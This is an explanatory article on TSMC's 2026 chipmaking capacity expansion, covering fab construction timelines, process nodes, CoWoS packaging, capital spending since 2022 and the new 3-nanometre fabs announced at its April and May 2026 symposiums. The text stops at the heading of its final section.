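# TSMC's 2026 capacity expansion: the factories, processes and packaging lines announced in May 2026

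## How chipmaking capacity is built and counted

At its technology symposium in Hsinchu on 14 May 2026, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC raised its forecast for the world chip market in 2030 from $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion. It also planned to build nine phases (separately built and equipped sections) of chip factories and packaging plants during 2026, as Lee reported in *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026). TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors, so the pace at which it builds limits how many anyone can buy. Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts on the January earnings call that the big cloud companies had named TSMC's silicon as their bottleneck (TSMC, 2026).

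### From wafer to finished package

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to do only that, and in 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, according to TSMC's *Company Profile*. Nvidia, for example, designs its AI accelerators (chips for training or running AI models) and orders them from TSMC.

An accelerator starts as part of a bare wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres (12 inches) across. In a fab, or chip factory, machines repeatedly lay down thin films, print patterns on them with light and etch material away until the wafer carries a grid of identical chips. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) puts the number of steps at about 5,000. The printing machine exposes one field at a time, with a maximum area of about 858 square millimetres. This maximum, called the reticle size, limits the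 size of a single chip.

Testing then sorts the working chips from the failures, and a saw cuts the wafer apart. A phone processor is nearly finished at this point, but an AI accelerator still needs advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely into one unit. TSMC's CoWoS method places processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a shared connecting layer, and its SoIC method stacks chips directly on top of one another. A shortage in either wafer production or advanced packaging holds up the whole product, so extra wafers are of little use to a customer who has no packaging slot for them.

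### Wafers, nodes, phases and fabs

Capacity is usually measured in wafers per month. TSMC publishes a yearly total for all its plants, which according to its *fab capacity* page exceeded 17 million "12-inch equivalent" wafers in 2025, or about 1.4 million a month. The total is in equivalents because some older plants use smaller wafers; an 8-inch wafer has four-ninths the area of a 12-inch one.

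The monthly total is a poor guide to capacity for AI chips because it counts a wafer of simple sensor chips the same as a wafer of the most advanced processors. Tom's Hardware estimated that TSMC's 2-nanometre lines would reach around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, or roughly 6% of the total, and much of that output goes into phones. It based the estimate on press reports about the early 3-nanometre lines and TSMC's statement that first-year 2-nanometre output would be 45% higher.

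A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names such as 3-nanometre (N3) and 2-nanometre (N2) are labels that don't match the length of any part of the chip. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area or runs them on less power. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts he expects A14, the full generation after N2, to fit close to 20% more transistors into a given area. A foundry could therefore ship more computing power for years while producing the same number of wafers.

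"Fab" is the most ambiguous of these terms. TSMC numbers whole sites, which may contain many phases: Fab 18 in Tainan has eight, four for 5-nanometre and four for 3-nanometre chips. But people at TSMC also call a single phase a fab. The Taipei Times (2025) reported a plan for nine new "factories" in 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to spend $42 billion on expansion in 2025* quoted the TSMC executive Cliff Hou on nine new "fabs", then listed them phase by phase. By May 2026 the company was referring to nine "phases". The count includes packaging plants, and Tom's Hardware describes the work as "building or converting", so some of the nine may be existing space fitted with new equipment.

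Tom's Hardware compared the nine with a historical average of four a year. Hou's own figures were three a year from 2017 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, which average four over the eight years. Nine a year is more than double that average but only 80% above the 2021 to 2024 rate.

Output varies about tenfold between fabs. TrendForce reported that Fab 20, one of the two sites where TSMC started 2-nanometre production, was expected to produce 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC put the combined capacity of its four largest sites at more than 12.74 million wafers a year, an average of about 265,000 a month per site.

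A new site also adds very little capacity at first. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of these large sites rose from four to six, but their combined capacity rose by perhaps 2%, from 12.74 million wafers to what TSMC reports only as "more than 13 million". The two additions, Fab 20 and Fab 22, began volume production only in the last quarter of 2025. The company-wide total also hardly changed from the roughly 17 million wafers TSMC reported for 2024. Counting sites would therefore have suggested much faster growth, although these figures are rounded and conversions at older sites may have masked some of the increase.

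### An illustration: from wafers to accelerators

Take an imaginary chip of the full reticle size, 858 square millimetres. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 82 such chips if none of it went to waste. Rectangles do not fill a circle, however. A common approximation subtracts the loss around the rim:

chips per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of the chip. The result is 82 minus 23, or about 60 candidate chips per wafer. A line that processes 10,000 wafers a month produces about 600,000 of them a month, enough for 300,000 accelerators if each needs two.

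The total of 300,000 accelerators does not account for yield, the share of chips or packages that work. If 80% of the chips and 95% of the finished packages passed their tests (both percentages are invented), the total would fall to 228,000.

The same wafer holds about 640 phone chips of 100 square millimetres each. One two-chip accelerator therefore uses as much silicon as 21 phone chips, so a small number of AI customers can fill a fab that used to make chips for a very large number of phones.

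### Growth rates and what they hide

TSMC gave most of its May figures as compound annual growth rates. Such a rate is the constant yearly growth that would lead from the first figure to the last:

rate = (last ÷ first)^(1/number of years) − 1

Lee reported an annual growth rate of 70% from 2026 to 2028 for capacity at 2 nanometres, including the A16 variant. Over two years, that multiplies capacity by 1.7 × 1.7, or 2.89. The rate for CoWoS was more than 80% from 2022 to 2027. At 80%, capacity would grow almost nineteenfold in those five years. TSMC projected an elevenfold rise in wafer demand for AI accelerators between 2022 and 2026, equivalent to growth of 82% a year.

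Converting a growth rate into wafers requires a starting level. At 70% a year, capacity of 90,000 wafers a month grows to 260,000 after two years, while 30,000 grows to 87,000. Tom's Hardware had to piece together a starting figure for N2 from press reports to make this conversion.

The growth rate also doesn't show how capacity changes between the end years. If capacity is 100 in 2026 and 289 in 2028, the annual rate is 70% whether capacity in 2027 is 120 or 240. In October Wei expected 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Under the May forecast for 2028, that would leave less than 45% growth for that year, but the forecast had probably risen. When an analyst asked in July whether the May rates still held, Wei answered "now is bigger" and gave no number.

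The end year of a growth forecast also matters. Notebookcheck reported that in 2025 TSMC forecast CoWoS capacity growth at an annual rate of 80% from 2022 to 2025, which is just under a sixfold increase. The 2026 forecast has almost the same percentage but runs two years longer, so it ends with more than three times as much capacity.

### How long a fab takes

In April 2026 an analyst asked Wei about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a chip factory complex. Wei replied, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, and that there are no shortcuts. Ramping up means bringing a finished plant from its first production to full output. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026) described the one to two years as the time needed "to begin mass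 production", which would put even the first chips up to five years away, but Wei did not say that.

If TSMC breaks ground on a plant in 2026, the plant is ready in 2028 or 2029 and reaches full output between 2029 and 2031, so the nine phases of 2026 do not ease that year's shortage. Wei said in January that the 2026 budget would contribute "almost none" to that year's supply and a little in 2027, and that he was looking to 2028 and 2029 for the gap between demand and supply to narrow.

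The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab, for example, was complete by January 2026. TSMC planned to start moving in tools in the second half of the year, and volume production should begin in the second half of 2027. That is at least a year and a half between a finished building and the first volume production, and output still has to ramp up after that.

Other schedules look faster than Wei's rule. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production to start less than two years later, in the first half of 2028, as Evertiq reported in *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). Work may have begun before the announcement, or building at an established site may save time. The 2028 date is also for the start of production, and full output comes later.

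The rule is consistent with the company's count of its projects. If TSMC started nine new phases a year and each took two to three years, it would have 18 to 27 under construction at any time. Wei said in October that nearly 20 fab projects were under way.

These periods assume that the technology already exists. For a new node such as A14, Wei estimated five to seven years from development through construction to full production. He said in January that customers need two to three years to learn a new process well enough to design for it, and another one to two years to ramp up the product. A newcomer has to do all of this without experience. *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) cites an analyst who estimated that Terafab would need five to ten years.

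### Getting more from existing fabs

For 2026 and 2027, TSMC has to rely mainly on fabs it has already built or started. It can move tools from one node to another, as it is doing from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production, but this reduces capacity at the older node. It can also use lines built for one node to do some of the work for a neighbouring node.

Raising the yield produces more good chips without taking wafers from other customers. On a wafer with 60 candidate chips, raising the yield from 60% to 70% increases the number of good chips from 36 to 42, a gain of one-sixth.

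Capacity also depends on how the machines are run. Wafers travel in batches of 25, but a lithography tool processes them one at a time, so a whole batch can sit idle while the tool works through it. TSMC uses scheduling software to cut idle time and other software to judge when a machine's chamber actually needs cleaning. It has also used AI-assisted checks to shorten the validation of new tools by more than 20%, according to Tom's Hardware.

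In January Wei spoke of productivity gains of 1% or 2% from AI in TSMC's own fabs, and called them free. A 1% gain on 17 million wafers a year is about 14,000 a month, more than half of what TrendForce reported for Fab 20, but most of it would be on older nodes. On 2-nanometre lines running 90,000 wafers a month, a 1% gain is 900 wafers, enough for about 27,000 of the hypothetical two-chip accelerators before losses.

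## 2022 to 2025: AI demand outgrows TSMC's factories

TSMC entered 2026 short of wafers partly because it had spent less on factories in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. New fabs take years to build and ramp up, so spending in those two years strongly affects how much the company can produce in 2026 and 2027. TSMC had good reasons for the cut at the time, but it came just as the AI boom was starting.

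### Spending and revenue

TSMC's capital expenditure, its yearly spending on buildings and equipment, fell by about a sixth in 2023, stayed about the same in 2024 and did not pass its 2022 peak until 2025.

| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30.0 | 56.8 | 53% |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 75.9 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.4 | 69.3 | 44% |
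| 2024 | 29.8 | 90.1 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122 | 34% |

The spending column matches the totals of $167 billion over five years and $101 billion over the last three, which TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, gave on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

TSMC's revenue grew by 61% between 2022 and 2025, while its capital expenditure grew by 13%. JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan pointed out this gap on the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), when the figures were roughly 50% and 10%. He said TSMC had increased its spending sharply ahead of growth in earlier cycles. Huang replied that if the company does its job right, revenue should grow faster than capital expenditure.

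That is a good result for shareholders, but a customer waiting for chips could see the same numbers as a sign that TSMC had built too little. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because revenue also rises when prices go up or customers move to more expensive nodes, and fabs that TSMC paid for in 2021 and 2022 were still adding output years later.

### The downturn of 2023

AI demand took off while most of the chip market was shrinking. On the *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) on 20 April, Wei said that chip designers had ended 2022 with much larger inventories than TSMC had expected, and that demand for phones and PCs was still weak. He forecast that TSMC's 2023 revenue would fall by a low to mid single-digit percentage. By July he expected a fall of about 10%, and the actual fall was close to 9%.

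A half-empty fab costs almost as much to own as a full one, so profit falls quickly when orders drop. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 62.2% in the last quarter of 2022 to 54.1% in the second quarter of 2023. That quarter, the company spent NT$251 billion on buildings and equipment but took in NT$167 billion from operations, though a tax payment of NT$120 billion accounts for the shortfall.

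AI sales were still too small to make up the difference. On TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Wei put AI processors for servers at about 6% of revenue, or about $4 billion a year, less than the $6.6 billion drop in total revenue in 2023. Adam Chang of Counterpoint Research concluded that AI was no panacea for the short-term weakness.

TSMC was also coming out of a large building programme. In April 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, it had announced plans to invest $100 billion over three years. It spent about $96 billion from 2021 to 2023, based on subtracting 2024 and 2025 from Huang's five-year total. Much of this investment had not yet produced revenue. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, pointed out on TSMC's April 2023 call that more than $40 billion of equipment and construction was still unfinished at the end of 2022. He asked what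 future revenue would justify adding the $32 billion to $36 billion budgeted for 2023.

On a TSMC call in July 2023, Huang said that spending had risen very fast in the past few years and would begin to level off as the company started to "harvest those investments". He did not blame the 2021 plan, but TSMC had reason to be wary of another surge in orders because the last one had just given way to a slump. Mark Liu, then chairman, told analysts on the same call that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI into the long term. He could not predict whether the sudden demand would continue or flatten out in 2024. TSMC's planners estimated demand by assuming that AI chips would make up a certain percentage of data-centre processors, but they had yet to test the model against real data.

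Huang also told analysts in July to expect spending near the low end of the 2023 range, but it came in below the range. Delays at the first Arizona fab pushed some spending into later years, though he said the effect was not large.

TSMC kept building factories, but in April 2023 it switched its planned Kaohsiung site from 28-nanometre production to more advanced nodes, because projects in Japan, China and possibly Europe would cover the demand for 28-nanometre chips. Kaohsiung became one of the first two sites to make 2-nanometre chips.

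The number of new factories also recovered before spending did. In Taipei Times' *Semiconductor revenue to grow by 10%*, TSMC manager Y.K. Hwang counted four fabs built in 2022, three in 2023, and seven factories planned for 2024, including two packaging plants. But TSMC spent slightly less in 2024 than in 2023. A factory building costs much less than the tools installed in it later.

### The packaging shortage and its moving end date

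The first sign of the shortage came on the April 2023 call. Huang had just said that weak customer demand would reduce packaging revenue that year from about 7% of TSMC's total to between 6% and 7%. Asked about capacity, Wei said a customer had phoned within the past two days to request a big increase in CoWoS, the packaging method that most AI accelerators need. TSMC was still evaluating the request.

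Three months later, Wei said that TSMC had no trouble making the wafers for AI chips but could not package all the chips customers wanted. The downturn had left room in the fabs, but the company had sized its CoWoS lines for a much smaller market. He expected the shortage to ease "probably towards the end" of 2024, and TSMC planned to double CoWoS capacity from 2023 to 2024. When an analyst asked whether this might lead to too much packaging capacity after 2024, Wei said that was not a concern for the moment.

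By 2024 TSMC was planning larger expansions and expected the shortage to last longer. At that year's symposium, Hwang said CoWoS capacity would grow 60% a year through 2026, according to the Taipei Times. Longport's *TSMC Conference Call* reported that in July TSMC expected capacity to at least double in 2024 and again in 2025. Wei still thought supply would remain very tight, probably through 2025, and said he hoped it could ease in 2026, as quoted in Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q2*.

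The company seems to have come close to this pace. In 2026, Lee reported a growth rate of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, a little short of doubling every year, though part of that growth was still a forecast.

In October 2025 Wei gave no end date and said only that TSMC was working to narrow the gap. In January 2026 he was looking to 2028 and 2029 for relief. The expected date had moved from late 2024 to 2026 and then to the end of the decade, and the wait was longer each time. These forecasts covered two overlapping shortages. In 2023 Wei was talking only about packaging, whereas in January 2026 he named silicon, meaning the chips themselves, as the bottleneck.

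TSMC had underestimated how fast AI would grow. In July 2023 it forecast that revenue from AI processors would grow by close to 50% a year for five years, reaching a low-teens percentage of total revenue. AI accelerators reached a high-teens percentage in 2025, after two years. AI revenue rose from about $4 billion to more than $20 billion in that time, more than doubling each year. The 2023 category was slightly different because it included CPUs used for AI, but that cannot explain a gap of this size.

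### Elevenfold demand for AI wafers

At the May 2026 symposium, TSMC described the same growth in wafers. It projected, as Lee reported, that demand for AI accelerators would rise elevenfold from 2022 to 2026, or 82% a year. If demand was 100 in 2022 and grew steadily, it would be 182 in 2023, 332 in 2024, 604 in 2025 and 1,100 in 2026. The increase in 2026 alone would be almost five times the demand in 2022. At that rate, capacity that is one year behind would leave nearly half of demand unmet.

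The figure measures customers' demand for wafers, which may be more than TSMC can make. Its last year was still a forecast in May, and it starts from a low base because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022.

Capacity for advanced chips grew much more slowly. Hwang put the combined growth of 7-nanometre, 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre capacity at 25% a year from 2020 to 2024, which multiplies capacity by 2.4 over the four years. Hou gave the same annual rate for 3-nanometre capacity from 2022 to 2027, according to Taipei Times' *TSMC expects 70% 2nm growth* (2026).

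The effect of elevenfold demand on such a fab network depends on how much of it AI used at the start, and TSMC gave no wafer count with the projection. If accelerators took 2% of advanced wafers in 2022, they would need 9% after an elevenfold rise in demand and a 2.4-fold rise in capacity, with little effect on other customers. If they started at 10%, they would need 45%. That would leave about 1.5 times as many wafers for phone and PC chips as in 2022, even though total capacity had more than doubled.

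Brown's account of the symposium, *TSMC Symposium* (2026), gives a different end year. It reported that demand would grow elevenfold between 2022 and 2027, which would lower the annual growth rate from 82% to 62%. TSMC's *Market Outlook* (2026), the public page for the company's April symposium in North America, has no figures that could show which end year is correct.

The evidence favours 2026. Lee took the figure from TSMC's presentation materials, while Brown was summarising a speech by TSMC vice president B.Z. Tien. Focus Taiwan reported that Tien also gave a growth rate for advanced packaging that ran through 2027. Brown mentions the CoWoS rate without an end year, so the two rates may have been mixed up.

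Brown also applied the elevenfold rise to all "AI and high-performance compute chips", which is implausible. TSMC's high-performance computing business includes PC processors and brought in about $7 billion in the first quarter of 2023, or $29 billion at an annual rate. Eleven times that would be more than $300 billion, over two and a half times the company's total revenue in 2025. The narrower category and the earlier year are more plausible.

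### October 2025: wafers run short too

On 16 October 2025 Wei told analysts that capacity for everything related to AI was "very tight" in both wafer production (the front end) and packaging (the back end). In July 2023 he had reported a problem only with packaging.

TSMC had limited ability to make more 3-nanometre wafers. Wei said the company planned to use new buildings for 2-nanometre production and to support 3-nanometre demand by shifting capacity between the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre nodes. By then TSMC had budgeted $40 billion to $42 billion for 2025 and was speeding up its expansion in Arizona, but little of this could produce wafers within a year.

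Better chips met some of the demand. Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked how TSMC could keep up when the number of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, was growing far faster than the mid-40s percent a year that TSMC then forecast for its AI accelerator revenue. Wei replied that each new node and chip design handles many more tokens, so the number of wafers need not grow as fast. He agreed with Lu that these improvements could meet the growth in token use.

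The company had also changed how it estimated demand. Wei conceded that accurate forecasts were very hard so early in the spread of AI. TSMC now talked directly to its customers' customers, such as search engine and social media companies, and looked at how they were using AI. This is better evidence than the untested model of 2023, although companies competing for scarce chips have a reason to ask for more than they need. In 2023, an analyst had asked Liu how TSMC could tell whether such bookings were real.

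At an industry awards event in San Jose on 20 November 2025, Wei estimated that TSMC's advanced-node capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to consume, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (2025). This was an informal remark about customers' plans rather than a formal forecast based on firm orders. If he meant that those customers wanted three times what TSMC could make, TSMC would need about five years to close the gap at the old growth rate of 25% a year, even if their plans grew no further.

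## January to April 2026: a larger budget and more 3-nanometre factories

On 15 January 2026, TSMC told analysts that its capital budget for the year would be $52 billion to $56 billion, the largest in its history and 27% to 37% more than the $40.9 billion it spent in 2025. In April it raised its plan to the top of that range. It also departed from a long-standing practice by adding factories for 3-nanometre chips, which it had already been making for more than three years.

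### The January budget and its risk

Huang allocated about 70% to 80% of the money to advanced processes and about 10% to specialty ones. The remaining 10% to 20% would go to advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and other items, which together used to get less than 10%.

The amount of new capacity TSMC can buy will rise by less than its budget. Huang said, without giving figures, that capacity for a thousand 2-nanometre wafers a month costs substantially more to build than the same capacity at 3 nanometres, and that A14 will cost more still. If the cost per wafer of capacity rose by 20%, for example, a budget 32% larger would pay for only 10% more new capacity.

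TSMC expected its revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026, to almost $159 billion. Its budget was 33% to 35% of that, about the same share as in 2024 and 2025 and well below the 48% of 2022.

The company also raised its forecast for AI accelerator revenue. It now expected growth in the mid-to-high 50s per cent a year from 2024 to 2029, up from the mid-40s. Over five years, growth of 45% a year multiplies revenue by 6.4 and growth of 57% multiplies it by 9.5, so the change raised the implied revenue for 2029 by about half. TSMC's total revenue would grow by nearly 25% a year over the same period and roughly triple, so the share from AI accelerators would also have to roughly triple.

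Hariharan, the JPMorgan analyst, told Wei that investors were worried about an AI bubble. Wei replied that he was "also very nervous about it" and that spending so much without care would be "a big disaster". He had talked for three or four months with TSMC's customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and one said AI was attracting more users to its social media software. He also checked their finances and found them "very rich".

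Laura Chen of Citigroup asked about another risk, the supply of electricity for data centres. Wei said a cloud company had told him it had begun planning for this five or six years earlier. TSMC had also looked into the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems and found no problem so far. He worried first about Taiwan's electricity supply, because TSMC needs it for its own expansion.

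Wei's checks are good evidence that the cloud companies could pay for their chips in 2026. They are weaker evidence about 2028 and 2029, when most of the capacity from this budget should arrive, because the results he saw came from AI systems already in use. Wei said he did not know whether the industry could have three, four or five good years in a row, though AI demand looked "endless" to him.

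### The top of the range in April

On 16 April TSMC told analysts that it now expected to spend towards the high end of the range, which Huang later put at $56 billion, only $2 billion above the midpoint. Wei said this was because demand kept rising and TSMC was pressing its suppliers to deliver equipment sooner. Earlier deliveries mean earlier payments, so some of the increase may be spending TSMC would otherwise have made in 2027.

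TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter. To reach $56 billion, it would have to spend about $15 billion in each of the remaining three quarters.

Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked for a three-year spending total, as in the $100 billion plan of 2021. Huang declined to give one, but repeated that spending over the next three years would be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the previous three. TSMC raised the 2026 budget again in July, to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and kept that range in October, as 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会* ("TSMC earnings call").

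Wei now spoke of annual growth "toward higher 50s" for AI accelerators, a category that covers graphics processors, custom AI chips and the controllers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Charles Shi of Needham asked whether TSMC would add the CPUs that increasingly work alongside them. Wei said the company still left CPUs out of the growth figure because it could not tell those for AI servers from those for conventional servers.

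### Why TSMC is adding 3-nanometre fabs

In the past, TSMC set a target capacity for each node and stopped adding capacity once it reached that target. In October 2025 it was still reserving new buildings for 2-nanometre production. Wei announced on 16 April that the company would build more 3-nanometre capacity as well, because AI demand for the node was strong.

The old practice made sense when a node had a short peak. Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, said on the January call that revenue from a new node used to peak in its second or third year of mass production. A new fab takes two to three years to build, so a fab started in response to strong demand would have opened just as customers were leaving for the next node. Lin said revenue now stays high into the fourth or fifth year. Wei attributed this to a second and third wave of customers following the first.

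3-nanometre capacity is scarce because so many kinds of product need it. Wei listed smartphones, AI and other high-performance computing, cars and connected devices. He also mentioned the base dies of HBM, the chips at the bottom of each memory stack that connect it to the processor. An AI accelerator can therefore need 3-nanometre wafers for both its processors and the base dies of its memory. When Haas Liu of Bank of America asked which of these uses had led TSMC to expand, Wei said it was AI and high-performance computing.

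AI growth has displaced little of TSMC's smartphone business. Higher memory prices hurt sales of cheaper phones and PCs, but Wei said that high-end phones, which use TSMC's most advanced chips, continued to do better. Revenue from smartphone chips of all nodes fell from about $10.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, revenue from high-performance computing rose from about $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion. That increase of about $13.3 billion was slightly larger than the increase in the whole company's revenue.

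Customers also have few alternatives, because they cannot simply move a 3-nanometre design to a 2-nanometre line. SemiWiki, an industry website, argues that TSMC's 3-nanometre process has no competition among foundries. That may be too strong, since analysts on the April call said that Tesla had signed deals with Samsung and that Samsung was making Nvidia's LPU, an AI chip. Wei promised not to "play favorites" among customers while capacity was short, but he did not explain how TSMC divides its wafers among them.

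TSMC also has a financial reason to keep investing in the node. Liu noted that some of the equipment installed for the start of production in late 2022 will be fully depreciated by 2027, meaning TSMC will have finished charging its purchase price against profit. Huang said that margins on older nodes are generally very high after that point. New fabs do not get this benefit straight away, because TSMC must first depreciate their equipment.

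### The new fabs in Tainan

In April, Wei listed three new 3-nanometre fabs. One is in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2027. The others are TSMC's second fab in Arizona, due in the second half of 2027, and its second fab in Japan, due in 2028.

Of the three fabs, only the one in Tainan was an addition to TSMC's earlier construction plans. The Arizona building was already complete, and TSMC had begun work on the Japanese one, which it originally planned for 7-nanometre-class production, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC saves time by using existing projects for 3-nanometre production.

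The first wafers from the new Tainan fab should come within 15 months of the announcement, much sooner than the two to three years Wei gave. TSMC must either have started work well before April or be fitting out a building it already had. Focus Taiwan described the project as new production lines, which would fit either explanation.

Tainan is the obvious place for the expansion because TSMC already makes both 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre chips there, at Fab 18. On 29 December 2022, the company held a ceremony to mark the start of 3-nanometre volume production and a construction milestone for the site's eighth phase. TSMC's press release for the ceremony, *台積公司舉辦3奈米量產暨擴廠典禮 締造先進製程重要里程碑* (2022), put the total investment in Fab 18 at more than NT$1.86 trillion, an average of about NT$230 billion ($7 billion to $8 billion) for each of the eight phases. Each phase has a clean room of 58,000 square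 metres, twice the size of one in a standard logic fab. A new phase in 2026 could cost a different amount, but these figures give an idea of the scale.

TSMC usually gives its newest node priority for land in Taiwan, because production engineers need to work closely with the research teams while they ramp it up. The Tainan project is a second exception to this practice. It does not directly displace 2-nanometre production, which is ramping up in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, but both nodes need equipment and construction workers.

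In October, TSMC announced another Tainan fab, due in the first half of 2028, which increased the plan from three new fabs to four within six months. According to 张, Wei attributed the decision to strong customer demand and said that the first Tainan fab was still on schedule. When the additional fab opens, the 3-nanometre process will have been in volume production for more than five years. TSMC also plans to start volume production in 2028 of A14, which is two full generations newer.

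### More 3-nanometre wafers from existing space

Until the new fabs open, TSMC's main way to make more 3-nanometre wafers is to convert 5-nanometre lines. According to Tom's Hardware, the 3-nanometre process reuses 85% to 90% of the 5-nanometre tools. TSMC can therefore leave most of a line in place and replace or add the remaining tools. Much of this work can be done within Fab 18.

However, TSMC can convert only as much 5-nanometre capacity as its customers for that node can spare, and the node still brought in more revenue than any other in the first quarter of 2026.

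Sharing capacity is more flexible. TSMC moves work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, so a step that is holding up one line can run on a suitable machine in another. At Fab 18 it has made more equipment common to the 5- and 3-nanometre nodes and plans their production together. Sharing works only when the other line has spare machine time and the machine meets the requirements of the more advanced process.

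The company is also closing two old fabs, Fab 2 and Fab 5. Fab 2 uses 6-inch wafers, which have a quarter of the area of a 12-inch wafer. Fab 5 uses 8-inch wafers and specialises in gallium nitride, a material used in power chips. Wei said in April that TSMC would use the space to support leading-edge products and had enough capacity elsewhere for the two fabs' existing customers.

He did not say what would go into the buildings. In January, Arthur Lai of Macquarie had asked about reports in the Taiwanese press that TSMC would convert older fabs to advanced packaging. Wei confirmed only that the company was reducing its 6-inch and 8-inch capacity. The closures are useful mainly because they free floor space, since machines for small wafers cannot process 12-inch ones.

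TSMC's revenue figures suggest that its effort to get more from existing fabs is working. The table shows each node's share of wafer revenue.

| Quarter | Total revenue ($ billion) | 2 nm | 3 nm | 5 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 33.7 | – | 28% | 35% | 14% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 35.9 | – | 25% | 36% | 13% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 46.7 | 8% | 33% | 28% | 10% |

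If wafers made up a constant share of total revenue, 3-nanometre revenue grew by more than 60% between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while 5-nanometre revenue grew by about 11%. None of the new 3-nanometre fabs had opened by then. Some of the growth may have come from higher prices or from tools that TSMC had ordered earlier for Fab 18, so the figures do not show how many wafers came from conversion.

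### The April symposium in Santa Clara

On 22 April, six days after its earnings call, TSMC held its North America Technology Symposium in Santa Clara, California. The symposium is the company's largest annual customer forum, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*. The main product news was A13, a smaller version of A14 (TSMC, 2026).

At the event, TSMC also announced much of the news that it repeated in Hsinchu three weeks later. TSMC executive Kevin Zhang presented the $1.5 trillion market forecast at a press briefing before the symposium (Nenni, *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview*, 2026).

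Cliff Hou, the executive who had listed the nine fabs planned for 2025, gave most of the capacity figures in a talk. They included the annual growth of 70% for 2-nanometre capacity and more than 80% for CoWoS, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026). He also gave the figure of nine phases a year, as Nenni (2026) reported in *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*.

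Hou's talk also included the elevenfold increase in wafers for AI accelerators from 2022 to 2026. Nenni and Tom's Hardware both describe it as growth in the wafers TSMC ships, whereas the reports from Hsinchu describe it as growth in demand. If the April wording is right, the figure measures what TSMC expects to deliver and excludes orders it cannot fill. Nenni and Tom's Hardware also both give 2026 as the end year, which is further evidence against Brown's 2027. Hou added that shipments of chips larger than 500 square millimetres would rise sixfold over the same period.

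Reports of the talk differ on the growth of 3-nanometre capacity. Focus Taiwan and the Taipei Times gave a rate of about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027 for 3-nanometre capacity alone, which would triple it over the five years. Nenni and Tom's Hardware applied the 25% to 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre capacity combined.

The combined figure is much more plausible. TSMC announced 3-nanometre volume production only two days before the end of 2022, so tripling that year's 3-nanometre capacity would have left the company with very little of it in 2027. Nenni's summary mistakenly gives the 70% figure for 2-nanometre capacity as a total instead of a yearly rate, but Tom's Hardware, which worked from TSMC's presentations, also reported a combined figure.

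The correction means 3-nanometre capacity is growing much faster than 25% a year. Suppose TSMC had 100 units of 5-nanometre capacity in 2022 and none at 3 nanometres. Growth of 25% a year would bring the total to 305 in 2027. If 5-nanometre capacity stayed at 100, 3-nanometre capacity would reach 205, or two-thirds of the total. If TSMC converted 30 units of 5-nanometre capacity into 30 units of 3-nanometre capacity, the split would be 70 units at 5 nanometres and 235 at 3 nanometres.

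The total would be 305 in both cases, because conversion only moves capacity from one node to the other. To triple the combined capacity, TSMC has to install more tools or get more wafers from the ones it has. Its new fabs can contribute little by 2027, because the first one in Tainan and the one in Arizona will have just started production and the other two are not due until 2028.

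## 14 May 2026: what TSMC announced in Hsinchu

TSMC presents its plans to customers every year in a series of symposiums. In 2026 the series opened in Santa Clara in April, reached Hsinchu on 14 May and went on to Shanghai and Yokohama. According to TSMC (2026), a record of more than 9,100 people took part in person or online. TSMC had already announced much of the news in Santa Clara, but the Hsinchu reports are the most useful on the factories because they give the number under construction and their locations.

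### The three main talks

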